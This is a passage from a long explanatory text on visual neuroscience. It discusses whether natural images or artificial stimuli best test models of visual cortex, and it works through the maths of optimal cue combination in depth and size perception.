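Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence available in 2005 could not establish it. The model would predict poorly whether it lacked known mechanisms or V1 contained unknown ones. Rust and Movshon accepted that nobody could tell which was the case until someone could fit the full model. Carandini and colleagues likewise left open whether the known mechanisms are the only essential ones. The question was still unsettled in 2019, when the review *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision* described the understanding of sensory processing as far from complete, especially for inputs with the large range of intensities and strong correlations found in natural scenes.

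Rust and Movshon were equally doubtful about a more theoretical use of natural images, in which scientists calculate what kind of neurons would process natural scenes best and compare them with real neurons. Olshausen and Field had done this in 1996 by looking for a sparse code, in which only a few neurons are active for any given image. Other researchers had optimised for statistical independence instead. The details of the calculated neurons depend on the goal chosen, and nobody knows which goals the brain's codes satisfy, so Rust and Movshon thought the method could give only a qualitative impression of real neurons.

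They thought that responses to natural scenes would always be the standard for judging a model, but that scientists should build the model with artificial stimuli. If a model combined every known mechanism and still failed on natural scenes, the failure would show that something was missing. To find out what, they argued, scientists would have to design artificial stimuli that test particular hypotheses, preferably with the structure of natural images in mind.

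Rust and Movshon also made an exception for neurons with complex properties and unknown circuitry, such as those in higher cortical areas. Natural stimuli may be the best way, or even the only way, to begin studying these neurons. A neuron that responds to faces would rarely fire to white noise, because white noise rarely looks like a face. Once exploration has found stimuli that work, Rust and Movshon expect scientists to go back to hypotheses and controlled tests. They thought that research on V1 had already reached this stage, but Olshausen and Field disagreed. Anyone who believes that 85% of V1 is unexplained has reason to treat it more like the higher areas.

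### Between gratings and photographs

Movshon had not changed his mind by the 2016 symposium. In his abstract for the Vision Sciences Society, he wrote that lines, gratings, random dots and textures with controlled statistics had given a clear picture of many visual mechanisms and allowed principled tests of theories, and he asked what more a reasonable person could want.

Roland Fleming studies why silk looks soft, why honey looks runny and how people can tell wax is translucent. Gratings don't look soft or runny, so he needs real or photorealistic stimuli to produce these experiences. He called himself a "reluctant photorealist", and he hoped that analysing computer simulations would eventually lead to simpler stimuli that still look like silk or honey. This plan is close to the two stages that Rust and Movshon described for higher cortical areas.

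David Brainard presented physically accurate computer graphics as a compromise between real scenes and simple stimuli for studying the perceived colour of objects. Experimenters can light real objects in a fairly natural arrangement, but will find it hard to vary them in theoretically interesting ways. If they use spots of light on plain backgrounds, they may be able to describe people's responses completely, but that description may not help predict how real objects look. With simulated scenes, they can start simply and add the complications of natural viewing one at a time to see which of them change the result. This partly answers Rust and Movshon's objection, because whoever builds the scene can decide which features vary together, but the program may still omit complications that matter.

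Other speakers combined natural and artificial stimuli differently. Wendy Adams built her collection of scenes to learn which shapes and surfaces are common, on the theory that the visual system uses such knowledge to interpret ambiguous images. Jenny Read relied on the untrained behaviour of praying mantises, so her displays had to be lifelike enough to make the insects strike at their prey, yet artificial enough to define the prey by disparity alone. She admitted that her laboratory sometimes ended up with the disadvantages of both kinds of stimuli.

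Johannes Burge offered the most direct challenge to Rust and Movshon's division of labour. He said the field was full of models that account beautifully for responses to artificial stimuli but generalise poorly to natural ones. His own group worked out how an ideal observer would estimate disparity, speed and motion in depth from natural stimuli, and used the results to predict how well people do these tasks. He reported that the same processing rules also predict people's performance with classic artificial stimuli. If so, scientists can sometimes build a model from natural stimuli and test it on artificial ones, at least where they can define the task precisely enough to say what an ideal observer would do.

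### A model that fitted the photographs but not the stripes

*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo, 2019) later showed that a model of human vision fitted to natural images alone can get a basic fact about vision wrong. The researchers fitted their model to a large database of photographs damaged by compression, noise and other distortions, along with people's ratings of the damage. The model's error suggests that such ratings are not a complete training set for a model of human vision.

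A faint pattern of stripes is harder to see on top of another pattern than on a plain background, an effect called masking. Masking is strongest when the two patterns are similar. Fine stripes, for example, are harder to see against other fine stripes than against broad ones.

Models of V1 usually explain masking by divisive normalisation, in which neurons reduce one another's responses. In a simplified form, the response of a sensor is

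response = e / (b + h₁e₁ + h₂e₂ + …).

Here e is the sensor's own input, b is a constant, and the sum adds up the inputs of the sensor and its neighbours, each multiplied by a weight h. Suppose e is 10, b is 5 and the sensor's weight on itself is 1. On a plain background, the response is 10/15, or 0.67. A background that adds 20 units to the input of neighbouring sensors with a weight of 1 reduces the response to 10/35, or 0.29. If those sensors have a weight of only 0.2, because they prefer a different width of stripe, the response is 10/19, or 0.53. To reproduce masking, a model needs suitable values of these weights.

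In the first model that Martinez-Garcia and colleagues tested, only sensors that preferred the same stripe width and orientation could reduce one another's responses at this stage. They fitted the model to one twenty-fifth of the database, and it predicted people's ratings better than a widely used index of image quality did. Its responses to broad stripes were also plausible. But a background of broad stripes reduced its response to fine stripes as much as a background of fine stripes did, which contradicts what people see when they look at the patterns.

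They then built a second model, in which sensors with different preferences could affect one another. With standard weights and the first model's other settings, it made the same mistake. Guided by the striped patterns, they adjusted it by hand until broad stripes had less effect on the sensors for fine stripes and fine stripes had more. The adjusted model predicted the masking correctly, and its match with the ratings of photographs did not differ significantly from the unadjusted version's.

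They explain this by the database's lack of systematic examples of one stripe width masking another, which meant that fitting did not force the model to get this right. They suspect something similar happened at an earlier stage of the model, which converts light into perceived brightness. This conversion is strongly nonlinear in people but was almost linear in the fitted model, perhaps because the photographs covered only a small range of light intensities.

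The demonstration has limits. The first model could not directly represent effects between different stripe widths at its last stage, so its failure was partly due to its design. The researchers did not refit the second model to the database before adjusting it, so the study doesn't show that a flexible model trained on photographs must go wrong. The test was also qualitative, since the aim was to reproduce the general trend of masking rather than exact measurements. The comparison between the two versions of the second model is stronger evidence. They make different predictions about masking but predict the ratings about equally well, so the researchers could use the striped patterns, but not the ratings, to choose between them.

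Martinez-Garcia and colleagues present their results as support for Rust and Movshon, but they suggest alternating between natural and artificial stimuli, using large databases of natural images to set a model's main trends and artificial stimuli to correct the details. Rust and Movshon would have kept natural images for the final test of a model.

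## Whether responses to one kind of stimulus predict responses to the other

Experiments can settle part of the dispute over natural images. If a neuron processes photographs and gratings in the same way, a good model of its responses to one should also predict its responses to the other. Researchers have tested this for more than twenty years, first on individual neurons in cats and monkeys and more recently on tens of thousands of neurons in mice.

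### Fitting on one stimulus and testing on another

In 2012, Talebi and Baker described a typical design. They recorded from simple-type cells in area 18 of the cat's visual cortex while showing white noise, short bars and natural images. They used one set of responses to estimate a model of each cell's receptive field, a second to stop the model from fitting chance fluctuations, and a third to test the finished model. Because a model built from each kind of stimulus can be tested on all three, such recordings allow nine tests of each cell, three on the kind used to build the model and six on a different kind.

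Tests across the two kinds of stimulus need to be compared with tests within one kind. Suppose a model fitted to noise has a correlation of 0.6 with a cell's responses to new noise but only 0.3 with its responses to photographs. The drop alone doesn't show that the cell processes photographs differently. If the same type of model, fitted to photographs, also reaches only 0.3 on new photographs, then this type of model describes responses to photographs poorly even when fitted to them. If it reaches 0.6, different receptive fields are needed to describe responses to the two kinds of stimulus, though the cell itself may not have changed.

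### Correcting the score for noise

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron's response to the same film varies from one showing to the next. Experimenters therefore show the test film N times and average the responses. Let S be the variance over the course of the film of the response that the neuron would give without noise, and σ² the variance of the noise on a single showing. Averaging reduces the noise variance to σ²/N, so the highest correlation a model can expect is

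CC_max = √( S / (S + σ²/N) ).

Experimenters can estimate this limit by comparing the variance of the averaged response with the variance of responses to single showings. Dividing the model's correlation by the limit gives the noise-corrected correlation, which should be about 1 for a perfect model.

The correction can make a large difference. If S is 1 and N is 10, the limit is 0.73 when σ² is 9 and 0.95 when σ² is 1. A model with a corrected score of 0.7 would have raw correlations of 0.51 and 0.67 respectively, although it describes the neuron equally well in both cases.

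Comparing responses to different kinds of stimulus requires a correction for noise, because the noise depends on the stimulus. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision and low noise in V1 neurons* reports recordings from inside neurons in cat V1, where both the noise in responses and their consistency across repeats varied with the statistics of the image. Without a correction, an experimenter could mistake noisier responses for different processing.

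### Receptive fields that depend on the stimulus

David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques while showing them a rapid sequence of gratings and a stimulus that changed over space and time as natural scenes do. They fitted nonlinear models to each set of responses and found that the natural statistics altered the receptive fields.

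Ibbotson, Meffin and colleagues (2021), in *How Stimulus Statistics Affect The Receptive Fields of V1 Cells*, compared V1 neurons' responses to white noise and natural scenes. Their model could give a neuron several filters, each with its own map of weights, and combine the filters' outputs in many ways. Neurons mostly fired more and responded sooner to natural scenes, and the models fitted to natural scenes contained filters that were missing from the models fitted to noise. *How Stimulus Statistics Affect the Receptive Fields of Cells in Primary Visual Cortex*, a later account of the work in cats, concluded that how V1 neurons transmit information depends on context.

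The receptive field fitted to a neuron can change with the stimuli even if the neuron follows the same rule throughout. Suppose a neuron's response is the square of its input. A straight line fitted to the responses has a slope of 1 if the inputs run from 0 to 1, and a slope of 3 if they run from 1 to 2. Similarly, a simplified model of a neuron may need different weights for different stimuli because each set of stimuli covers a different part of the same rule. For this reason, Sharpee and Victor (2008), in *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry*, use the term "apparent" receptive fields. They compared two sets of stimuli with the same average values and the same correlations between pairs of points, so differences in these statistics could not explain any change in the receptive fields.

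The extra filters found with natural scenes might have a similar explanation. Ibbotson and colleagues gave both stimuli the same overall contrast, but white noise contains mostly low contrasts, while natural scenes contain more high ones. Suppose one of a neuron's filters affects its firing only when the filter's output is more than three standard deviations above average. With white noise, the outputs follow a bell curve, so this happens in 13 or 14 frames out of 10,000. Natural scenes produce very large outputs more often, and if those outputs follow a double exponential curve with the same standard deviation, about 72 frames out of 10,000 pass the threshold. An experimenter who uses natural scenes is therefore much more likely to detect this filter, even though the neuron has the same filters with both stimuli.

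The method of fitting can also introduce errors. Correlations between neighbouring points are a well-known source, but Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, showed that reverse correlation can give the wrong weights even without them. In natural stimuli, brightness is not distributed symmetrically around its average. Lesica and colleagues simulated a neuron that gives one brightness value a weight of 0.3 and another a weight of −0.15, or −0.5 times the first, and fires only when the total is positive. If the brightness values are independent but follow an exponential distribution, with many dim values and a few very bright ones, reverse correlation estimates the second weight at only −0.18 times the first, however long the recording lasts. Very bright second values silence the neuron,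 so their full suppressive effect can't be measured, and no values are dim enough to make up for this by raising the firing rate.

Lesica and colleagues corrected the error by giving less weight to stimuli that occur more often than others of the same overall strength. Other researchers used information theory to estimate filters without bias from the correlations in natural scenes. *Probing feature selectivity of neurons in primary visual cortex with natural stimuli* (2004) reports that the main parameters of V1 filters were consistent across noise, natural stimuli and gratings. Ordinary reverse correlation with the natural stimuli distorted the filters of most cells for which it found one.

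But some differences remain after such corrections. *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* (2006) again used information theory to compare responses in cat V1 to natural inputs and to noise of the same luminance and contrast. The neurons' filters changed in a way that increased the information their responses carried. This is better evidence of a real change in the neurons than a difference found by reverse correlation, because neither contrast nor a known bias of the method explains it.

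Details of a receptive field may also change while the mechanism stays the same. *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* (2013) uses responses to random bars to explain how V1 neurons come to prefer one direction of motion. The same explanation held for recordings from cat V1 made with natural films and with pink noise, in which coarse and slow changes are stronger than fine and fast ones.

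### Textures that distinguish V2 from V1

V2, the next visual area after V1, has receptive fields about twice as wide, but its neurons are about as selective for bars and gratings as V1 neurons. The two areas differ more clearly in their responses to natural textures.

*Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* (Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) used textures generated from 32 photographs. For each photograph, a computer program measured how a set of filters, roughly similar to V1 neurons, would respond, and how strongly the responses at different positions, orientations and scales were related. The program then adjusted white noise until its statistics matched the photograph's. The resulting texture resembles the one in the photograph without copying it. For comparison, the researchers made noise images with the same overall amount of each orientation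 and stripe width but without the higher-order relations.

V1 neurons fire equally to the two kinds of image on average, while V2 neurons fire more to the textures. Ziemba and colleagues studied 42 V2 neurons in three anaesthetised macaques, and measured the preference with an index:

(response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise).

The index averaged 0.08 (about 17% more spikes for the texture) when the image just filled the receptive field, and 0.18 (about 44% more) for the largest images. Not every V2 neuron preferred textures. The averages probably overstate the usual preference, because the researchers tested each neuron with textures that had already produced a large difference in either direction.

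The researchers enlarged the images by widening the window around them, so the part inside the receptive field stayed the same. The larger surroundings suppressed the response to noise more than the response to textures. The preference for large textures also took time to develop, which suggests it depends on connections within V2 or on feedback from other areas.

A model of V2 that accounts only for the overall amount of each orientation and stripe width would predict equal responses to a texture and its matched noise. Fitting the model to more gratings would not correct this error, and testing it on small patches would make the error look minor. But the textures are artificial too, since the researchers built them to isolate one kind of natural structure. Movshon, one of the researchers, had recommended with Rust in 2005 that scientists design stimuli this way.

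### A model of mouse cortex trained on natural films

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, note that models trained on natural films have usually predicted responses to other natural films well but responses to artificial stimuli poorly. They argue that a shortage of data limits such models. A recording session lasts about an hour, so a model trained on one session has only that much data about the visual cortex. They therefore combined recordings from several mice.

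Their neural network has four parts. The first uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse sees of the screen. The second accounts for the mouse's running speed and pupil width. The third and largest part, the core, extracts features from the film. The last part predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the core's 512 features at one location, using weights specific to that neuron.

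They trained a core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural films, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas of eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted the other parts of the network to four new mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of natural film for each. For comparison, they used the same data to train separate single-session models for each new mouse. These models had the same design but learned their own cores from scratch.

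The researchers tested both types of model on new natural films and on five kinds of stimulus that neither had encountered in training:

- still natural images
- drifting Gabors, which are patches of grating that fade out at the edges
- flashing dots with blurred edges
- pink noise that moves in one direction
- fields of dots that drift, expand, contract or rotate, with either half or all of the dots moving together.

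The models with the shared core did better on every kind of stimulus. On natural films, they reached a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of film data from each new mouse, while the single-session models needed more than an hour. On drifting Gabors, they passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural film data, while the single-session models needed more than an hour.

Both types of model predicted the same neurons' responses to the same Gabors, and only the training of the core differed, so the neurons can't explain why the single-session models did worse. Rust and Movshon had attributed poor predictions to mechanisms missing from the models. Wang and colleagues' result shows that too little training data can also cause poor predictions, even when the model's design is unchanged. Some earlier failures to predict responses to artificial stimuli may therefore have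 had little to do with how neurons process those stimuli.

For the median neuron, the predictions still missed more than half of the variance that a model could explain. A corrected correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of that variance, and one of 0.55 to about 30%. The rest could come from further weaknesses in the model or from differences in how neurons process the two kinds of stimulus, and the scores can't show how much comes from each.

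Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model reproduced properties that physiologists traditionally measure with artificial stimuli. They showed moving noise and flashing dots to three new mice, recording about 30,000 neurons, and gave the same stimuli to the models of those mice. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest orientation preference in the model, the median difference between the real and predicted preferred orientation was 4 degrees. With a looser criterion that included 43% of neurons, it was 7 degrees. Most neurons' responses depended too weakly on the position of the dots to give a clear preferred location. Among neurons with a strong location preference in the model, the median error in the predicted location was about 2 degrees of the visual field.

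These results show that responses to natural films contain a lot of information about how neurons respond to simple patterns, but not that natural films are the best stimuli for training a model. Wang and colleagues did not train a core on 900 minutes of noise or gratings and test it on natural films, so the shared core's advantage may come mostly from the amount of data.

### From natural films to chirps in the superior colliculus

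In *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*, Qiu, Schmors and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on signals arriving from the eye. The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that directs fast reactions such as fleeing a predator. The researchers recorded from the endings of retinal nerve fibres there in three awake mice. They showed the mice natural films and two artificial stimuli that physiologists use to sort retinal cells into types. One was a bright bar moving in eight directions. The other was a "chirp", in which the whole screen brightens and then flickers with changing speed and contrast.

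The researchers trained a network on the natural films only. For new films, its predictions had a median correlation of 0.50 with responses to single showings and 0.76 with responses averaged over repeats. Neither figure is corrected for noise, and the researchers used only the more reliable recording sites, about 17,000 of 64,000. The fibres also responded more reliably to chirps and bars than to films, so a direct comparison of raw scores would have favoured the artificial stimuli.

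Qiu and colleagues report that the model also accurately predicted responses to chirps and moving bars, including the fibres' preferred directions and orientations. They also trained a simple classifier to identify each site's type from the weights that the model had learned for it from natural films. The types were based on real responses to chirps and bars. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 73% across 20 categories, where guessing would give 5%. Differences between cell types defined with artificial stimuli therefore also affect responses to natural films.

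The researchers then simulated objects on a collision course with the mouse and used the model to predict responses they had not recorded. If an object with half-width l approaches at speed v, then at time t before the collision its distance is vt and its angular size is 2 arctan(l/vt). A cell that responds whenever the object reaches a certain angular size should therefore respond at a time before collision proportional to l/v, which is earlier for larger or slower objects. For example, if that time is always 8 times l/v, the object always covers about 14 degrees when the cell responds.

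In the model, a few fibre types followed this rule, with thresholds between about 10 and 15 degrees. Qiu and colleagues call the result a hypothesis because they have not yet tested it in mice. The model's success with chirps and bars makes the prediction worth testing, but neither of those stimuli combines expansion, darkening and movement as an approaching object does.

### What an average correlation can hide

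When a model trained on one kind of stimulus predicts responses to another, the simplest explanation is that the neurons process both in largely the same way. But a model can score well on average and still miss exceptions. Suppose a model predicts a neuron's response perfectly except in 5% of frames, when another mechanism reduces the response by one standard deviation. If those frames are spread evenly over strong and weak responses, the correlation between predicted and actual responses is still 0.98.

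Correlations also don't measure the overall size of responses. If gain control halved a neuron's response to every grating, a model without gain control would predict twice as many spikes as the neuron fires, but its correlation could still be 1 because its predictions would rise and fall with the real responses. Similarly, a model of V2 could score perfectly on textures and on matched noise when each is scored separately, without predicting that textures produce more spikes. To detect such errors, researchers can score both kinds of stimulus together or compare the predicted and actual numbers of spikes.

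None of the artificial stimuli in the two mouse studies was a cue conflict. Wang and colleagues, for instance, showed everything to the left eye on an ordinary screen, so they could not have made differences between the two eyes' images conflict with other depth cues. Responses to cue conflicts could be much harder to predict. A model trained only on the responses of the toy classifiers described earlier to ordinary inputs could not learn how those classifiers weigh their cues, because the cues always agree in such inputs.

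Real scenes provide more information because their cues agree only approximately. Small disagreements may be common enough for a model to learn how a neuron weighs two cues. But if neurons treat large disagreements differently, natural films will contain few examples of this. A model trained on these films could then predict responses to Gabors, dots and chirps very well and still be wrong about large conflicts. Researchers would have to record responses to such conflicts to find out.

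## Measuring cue weights with small conflicts

Suppose a person looks at a small block while holding it between finger and thumb, and judges its height by giving vision a weight of w and touch a weight of 1 − w. If vision and touch both indicate 55 mm, the combined estimate is 55w + 55(1 − w), which equals 55 for any w. Noise makes the two estimates differ slightly from one glance to the next, but the experimenter can't observe those differences, so they add a difference of known size to learn the weights from the person's judgements. If vision indicates 57 mm and touch 53 mm, each value of w gives a different combined estimate between 53 and 57 mm.

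### Perturbation analysis

Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, named their version of this method perturbation analysis, after a technique in engineering. The observer compares two displays. In the first, one cue indicates a depth of d and the other a depth of d + Δ. In the second, both cues indicate the same depth, d′, and the experimenter looks for the value of d′ at which the observer calls each display the deeper one half the time. If the observer averages the cues with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to one, then

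d′ = w₁d + w₂(d + Δ) = d + w₂Δ, so w₂ = (d′ − d)/Δ.

For example, if a conflict of 10 mm moves the match by 3 mm, the altered cue has a weight of 0.3. A weight below 0 or above 1 would be evidence against averaging. With more than two cues, the experimenter alters one at a time.

Matching has advantages over asking people to rate depth on a scale. People may convert perceived depth into ratings nonlinearly, and Landy and colleagues point out that a logarithmic conversion would make cues that multiply appear to add. Matching also cancels constant errors, because a cue that always adds 2 mm does so in both displays.

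Errors of scale don't cancel. Suppose an observer gives two cues equal weight, but estimates from one of them are only 80% of the true depth. Each extra millimetre in that cue raises the combined estimate by 0.4 mm, while each one in the congruent display raises it by 0.9 mm. The measured weight is therefore 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, instead of 0.5.

Landy, Maloney and Young reported early results for texture and motion in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*. The observer used one eye to view the front of a simulated cylinder that rocked back and forth and was shaped like a tin can squashed or stretched in depth. To set the texture cue, a program carved a cylinder of one depth out of a virtual block full of black balls, which left black spots on the surface. It then stretched the spotted surface to a second depth before rocking it. The shapes of the spots therefore indicated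 the first depth, while their movements indicated the second.

The experimenters also tried to exclude other cues. They hid the top and bottom edges, whose curvature would have revealed the shape, and randomly varied the speed and extent of the rocking so that the observer couldn't simply choose the faster display.

When motion indicated a depth of 6.6 cm and texture indicated depths from 4.4 to 8.8 cm, the matching depth rose linearly with texture depth. The slope, 0.62, is the weight of texture. At a texture depth of 8.8 cm, the predicted match is therefore about 6.6 + 0.62 × 2.2, or 8.0 cm. These data came from one observer, Young himself, but incomplete data from two others were consistent with his. Making the balls irregular made texture less reliable and reduced its weight.

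In *A perturbation analysis of depth perception from combinations of texture and motion*, Young, Landy and Maloney (1993) used the same two cues to test the main assumptions of the theory behind the method. In this theory, people average cues that roughly agree but give less weight to a cue that disagrees strongly with the rest. A large conflict could therefore make a cue's measured weight lower than its weight in ordinary scenes.

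Landy and colleagues compare measuring cue weights to research on colour vision, where a large change in a test light alters the eye's state of adaptation, and so the system under study, but a small change does not. Their method depends on an artificial conflict, but they expect clearer results when the display otherwise looks realistic and contains several cues.

Smaller conflicts make the estimate of a cue's weight less precise. If an experimenter can measure the match to within 0.5 mm, a conflict of 6 mm gives the weight to within about 0.08, but a conflict of 1 mm gives it only to within 0.5. Experimenters who use small conflicts therefore need many trials.

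### The average with the least variance

Perturbation analysis measures cue weights but does not explain their values. One theory is that the observer chooses the weights that make the combined estimate as consistent as possible.

Let vision and touch give estimates with independent errors, mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_T². If vision has weight w, the variance of the combined estimate is

σ² = w²σ_V² + (1 − w)²σ_T².

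This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when wσ_V² = (1 − w)σ_T². Solving for w gives

w = σ_T²/(σ_V² + σ_T²) = r_V/(r_V + r_T),

where r = 1/σ² is the reliability of each cue. Each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability. Putting this w back into the first equation gives

σ² = σ_V²σ_T²/(σ_V² + σ_T²), or 1/σ² = r_V + r_T.

The reliabilities add, so the combined estimate is always more reliable than the better cue alone. When the errors follow bell curves, the same average is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the height that makes the two readings most probable. Researchers often call the rule "maximum likelihood" or "optimal."

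Suppose the standard deviation is 1 mm for vision and 2 mm for touch. The reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm. If the person sees a height of 57 mm and feels one of 53 mm, the predicted estimate is 0.8 × 57 + 0.2 × 53 = 56.2 mm. The table shows the result of using other weights.

| Weight of vision | Average estimate with 57 mm seen and 53 mm felt | Standard deviation of the estimate |
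|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 mm | 2.00 mm |
| 0.5 | 55.0 mm | 1.12 mm |
| 0.6 | 55.4 mm | 1.00 mm |
| 0.7 | 55.8 mm | 0.92 mm |
| 0.8 | 56.2 mm | 0.89 mm |
| 0.9 | 56.6 mm | 0.92 mm |
| 1 | 57.0 mm | 1.00 mm |

Giving both cues equal weight is worse than ignoring touch. Near the best weight, however, precision changes very little.

Independent errors are an assumption, and Landy and colleagues see no reason to expect separate depth cues to meet it. If two equally reliable cues have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the standard deviation by only 13%, compared with 29% for independent errors. Vision and touch use different sense organs, so their errors are probably closer to independent than those of texture and disparity, which both come from the images in the eyes.

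### A ridge seen and felt

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published the best-known test of the rule in 2002. Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) call the experiment seminal in *Learning new perceptual skills*. Observers judged the height of a horizontal ridge, measured from its lower edge to its upper edge. They saw the ridge in a mirror that reflected a computer screen, through glasses that sent a different image to each eye. It appeared as a pattern of random dots 3 cm in front of a flat background.

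The observer's right hand was hidden beneath the mirror, and two motorised devices tracked the index finger and thumb. When the fingertips reached the edges of the simulated ridge, the devices pushed back, so the ridge felt solid. This let the experimenters set the seen and felt heights separately.

To make vision less reliable, they shifted each dot towards or away from the observer by a random amount. The range of these shifts was 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 3 cm step between ridge and background. They added no noise to touch.

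Four people who did not know the experiment's purpose took part. In some sessions they used only vision or only touch. They examined two ridges for a second each, one of them always 55 mm high, and chose the taller. The experimenters calculated thresholds from these choices. A threshold equals the standard deviation of a single estimate multiplied by √2, because each choice compares two noisy estimates. The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the ridge's height, or 4.7 mm. The threshold for vision rose from about 4% (2.2 mm) without added noise to 20% (11 mm) with the most noise.

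These thresholds predict the weights without data from conflicts. From the rounded figures, the predicted visual weight is about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise.

In the sessions that combined vision and touch, the seen and felt heights of one ridge averaged 55 mm but differed by 0, 3 or 6 mm in either direction. Observers compared it with a ridge whose seen and felt heights were equal, at between 47 and 63 mm. As the visual noise increased, observers gave less weight to vision and more to touch, and the measured weights were similar to the predicted ones. Because the noise level varied at random from trial to trial, observers must have set the weights during the one second in which they saw and felt each ridge.

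Thresholds with both cues were also similar to the predictions, which are about 2.0 mm without noise and 4.3 mm with the most noise. These predictions are only slightly lower than the thresholds for the best single cue, which are 2.2 and 4.7 mm. Intermediate noise levels give a stronger test, because the predicted gain is largest when vision and touch are about equally reliable.

These conflicts were small compared with the noise in the estimates. Without added noise, the thresholds imply standard deviations of about 1.6 mm for vision and 3.3 mm for touch. Even with a congruent ridge, the two estimates would then differ by 6 mm or more about one time in ten, and almost half the time with the most visual noise. When asked afterwards, none of the four observers said they had noticed a conflict.

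This result may explain why vision seemed to override touch in older experiments. In one, people grasped a square while viewing it through a lens that made it look rectangular, and the shape they perceived followed vision almost completely. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, vision dominated when the dots were clean and touch dominated when they were noisy, as the reliability rule predicts.

The rule seems to require observers to know how reliable their cues are. Landy and colleagues suggest that observers judge this from other information, such as the angle between the eyes, which indicates how far away an object is and so how far to trust disparity. Ernst and Banks pointed out that the brain might not need to calculate reliability. Suppose the activity of one group of neurons represents the seen height as a bell curve that peaks at 57 mm, and the activity of another represents the felt height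 as a broader curve that peaks at 53 mm. If the brain multiplied the two curves point by point, the product would peak at the reliability-weighted average, which is 56.2 mm for standard deviations of 1 and 2 mm.

A test with four observers and one kind of object is a narrow basis for a general rule. In *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, Helbig and Ernst (2007) extended the test from size to shape and noted that earlier studies had used virtual stimuli.

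### What congruent stimuli can check

The variance formula predicts how precise people should be when both cues are available, and experimenters can test this without any conflict between the cues. If people process conflicts differently from ordinary objects, the weights measured with conflicts may be misleading, but precision with congruent stimuli will be unaffected. Ernst and Banks pooled trials with and without conflicts to calculate their combined thresholds, so those thresholds were not a completely separate check.

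Conflicting and congruent stimuli test different parts of the theory. In the table, an observer who gives vision a weight of 0.7 or 0.9 makes estimates with a standard deviation only 3% above the minimum, so it is hard to infer the exact weights from precision with congruent stimuli. Conflicting stimuli distinguish these weights easily, because the average estimates are 55.8 mm for a weight of 0.7 and 56.6 mm for 0.9.

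But an observer who switches between cues can give the same mean estimate as one who averages them. Suppose an observer relies on vision alone in 80% of trials and on touch alone in the other 20%. With 57 mm seen and 53 mm felt, this observer's mean estimate is also 56.2 mm. When the seen and felt sizes match, however, the variance of the estimates is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, for a standard deviation of 1.26 mm, compared with 1 mm for vision alone and 0.89 mm for averaging.

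Switching would also make judgements more variable as the conflict grows, because the estimates would come from two groups that move further apart. In this example, a 4 mm conflict would raise the standard deviation to about 2.0 mm. Landy and colleagues looked for this increase in the cylinder experiment. The curves relating choices to depth moved sideways as the conflict changed but did not become shallower, which is evidence against switching.

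Scheller and colleagues tested 78 observers, using stimuli whose cues agreed to measure precision and stimuli whose cues conflicted to measure weights. The observers judged which of two successive squares was farther away. The squares had two familiar depth cues, disparity and size, and the experimenters also trained people to use a new one, the pitch of a sound. Some learned that a higher pitch meant a more distant square and others learned the reverse, so existing associations between pitch and distance couldn't explain the overall results.

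With disparity and size together, people were more precise than with their better single cue, and their precision did not differ significantly from the optimal prediction. This supports the averaging theory without relying on conflicts. Of the 70 people in this comparison, 52 were more precise with both cues and 18 were not. Some of the 18 may have shown no benefit by chance, because threshold measurements are noisy and the comparison used whichever single-cue result was better.

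With disparity and pitch, the two kinds of test gave different results. People gave disparity more weight when it was more reliable, as the theory predicts. But on average they were no more precise with both cues than with the better one alone, and only 31 of 63 showed any improvement. For the median person, one cue was 1.98 times as noisy as the other, so ideal averaging would have reduced the noise by only about 11%. Scheller and colleagues therefore checked 17 people whose cues were more evenly matched. Ideal averaging would have reduced their noise by at least 17%, but they did not improve significantly either.

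An experimenter who had used only conflicts might have concluded that people combined disparity with pitch the same way they combined disparity with size. Scheller and colleagues suggest that people who didn't benefit may have been switching between cues, which can also produce weights that follow reliability.

### The dispute over optimal weighting

Pedro Rosas and colleagues found a similar result in 2005, when people judged slant from texture and touch. People generally gave a cue more weight when it was more reliable, but they did not combine the cues optimally. In a 2018 review, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison argued that suboptimal decisions are common throughout perception, and that researchers should focus on explaining how people decide rather than on whether their decisions are optimal.

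Landy and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They proposed the optimal rule as a null hypothesis, so that departures from it would be evidence of the compromises made in human depth perception. They also argued that the rule is optimal only if its assumptions about noise are correct. An observer who guards against occasional large errors will do slightly worse than the optimal rule when there are none, but much better when there are some. On this view, a small shortfall in precision may result from a sensible strategy. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the broader theory harder to refute unless researchers specify the strategy in advance.

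In *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues*, Kemp, Cesanek and Domini (2023) raise the more basic objection that the usual theory assumes each cue is accurate on average, while many experiments have found systematic errors in perceived depth. They also cite evidence that when people report depth by adjusting a separate probe, the variability of their settings does not predict the cue weights.

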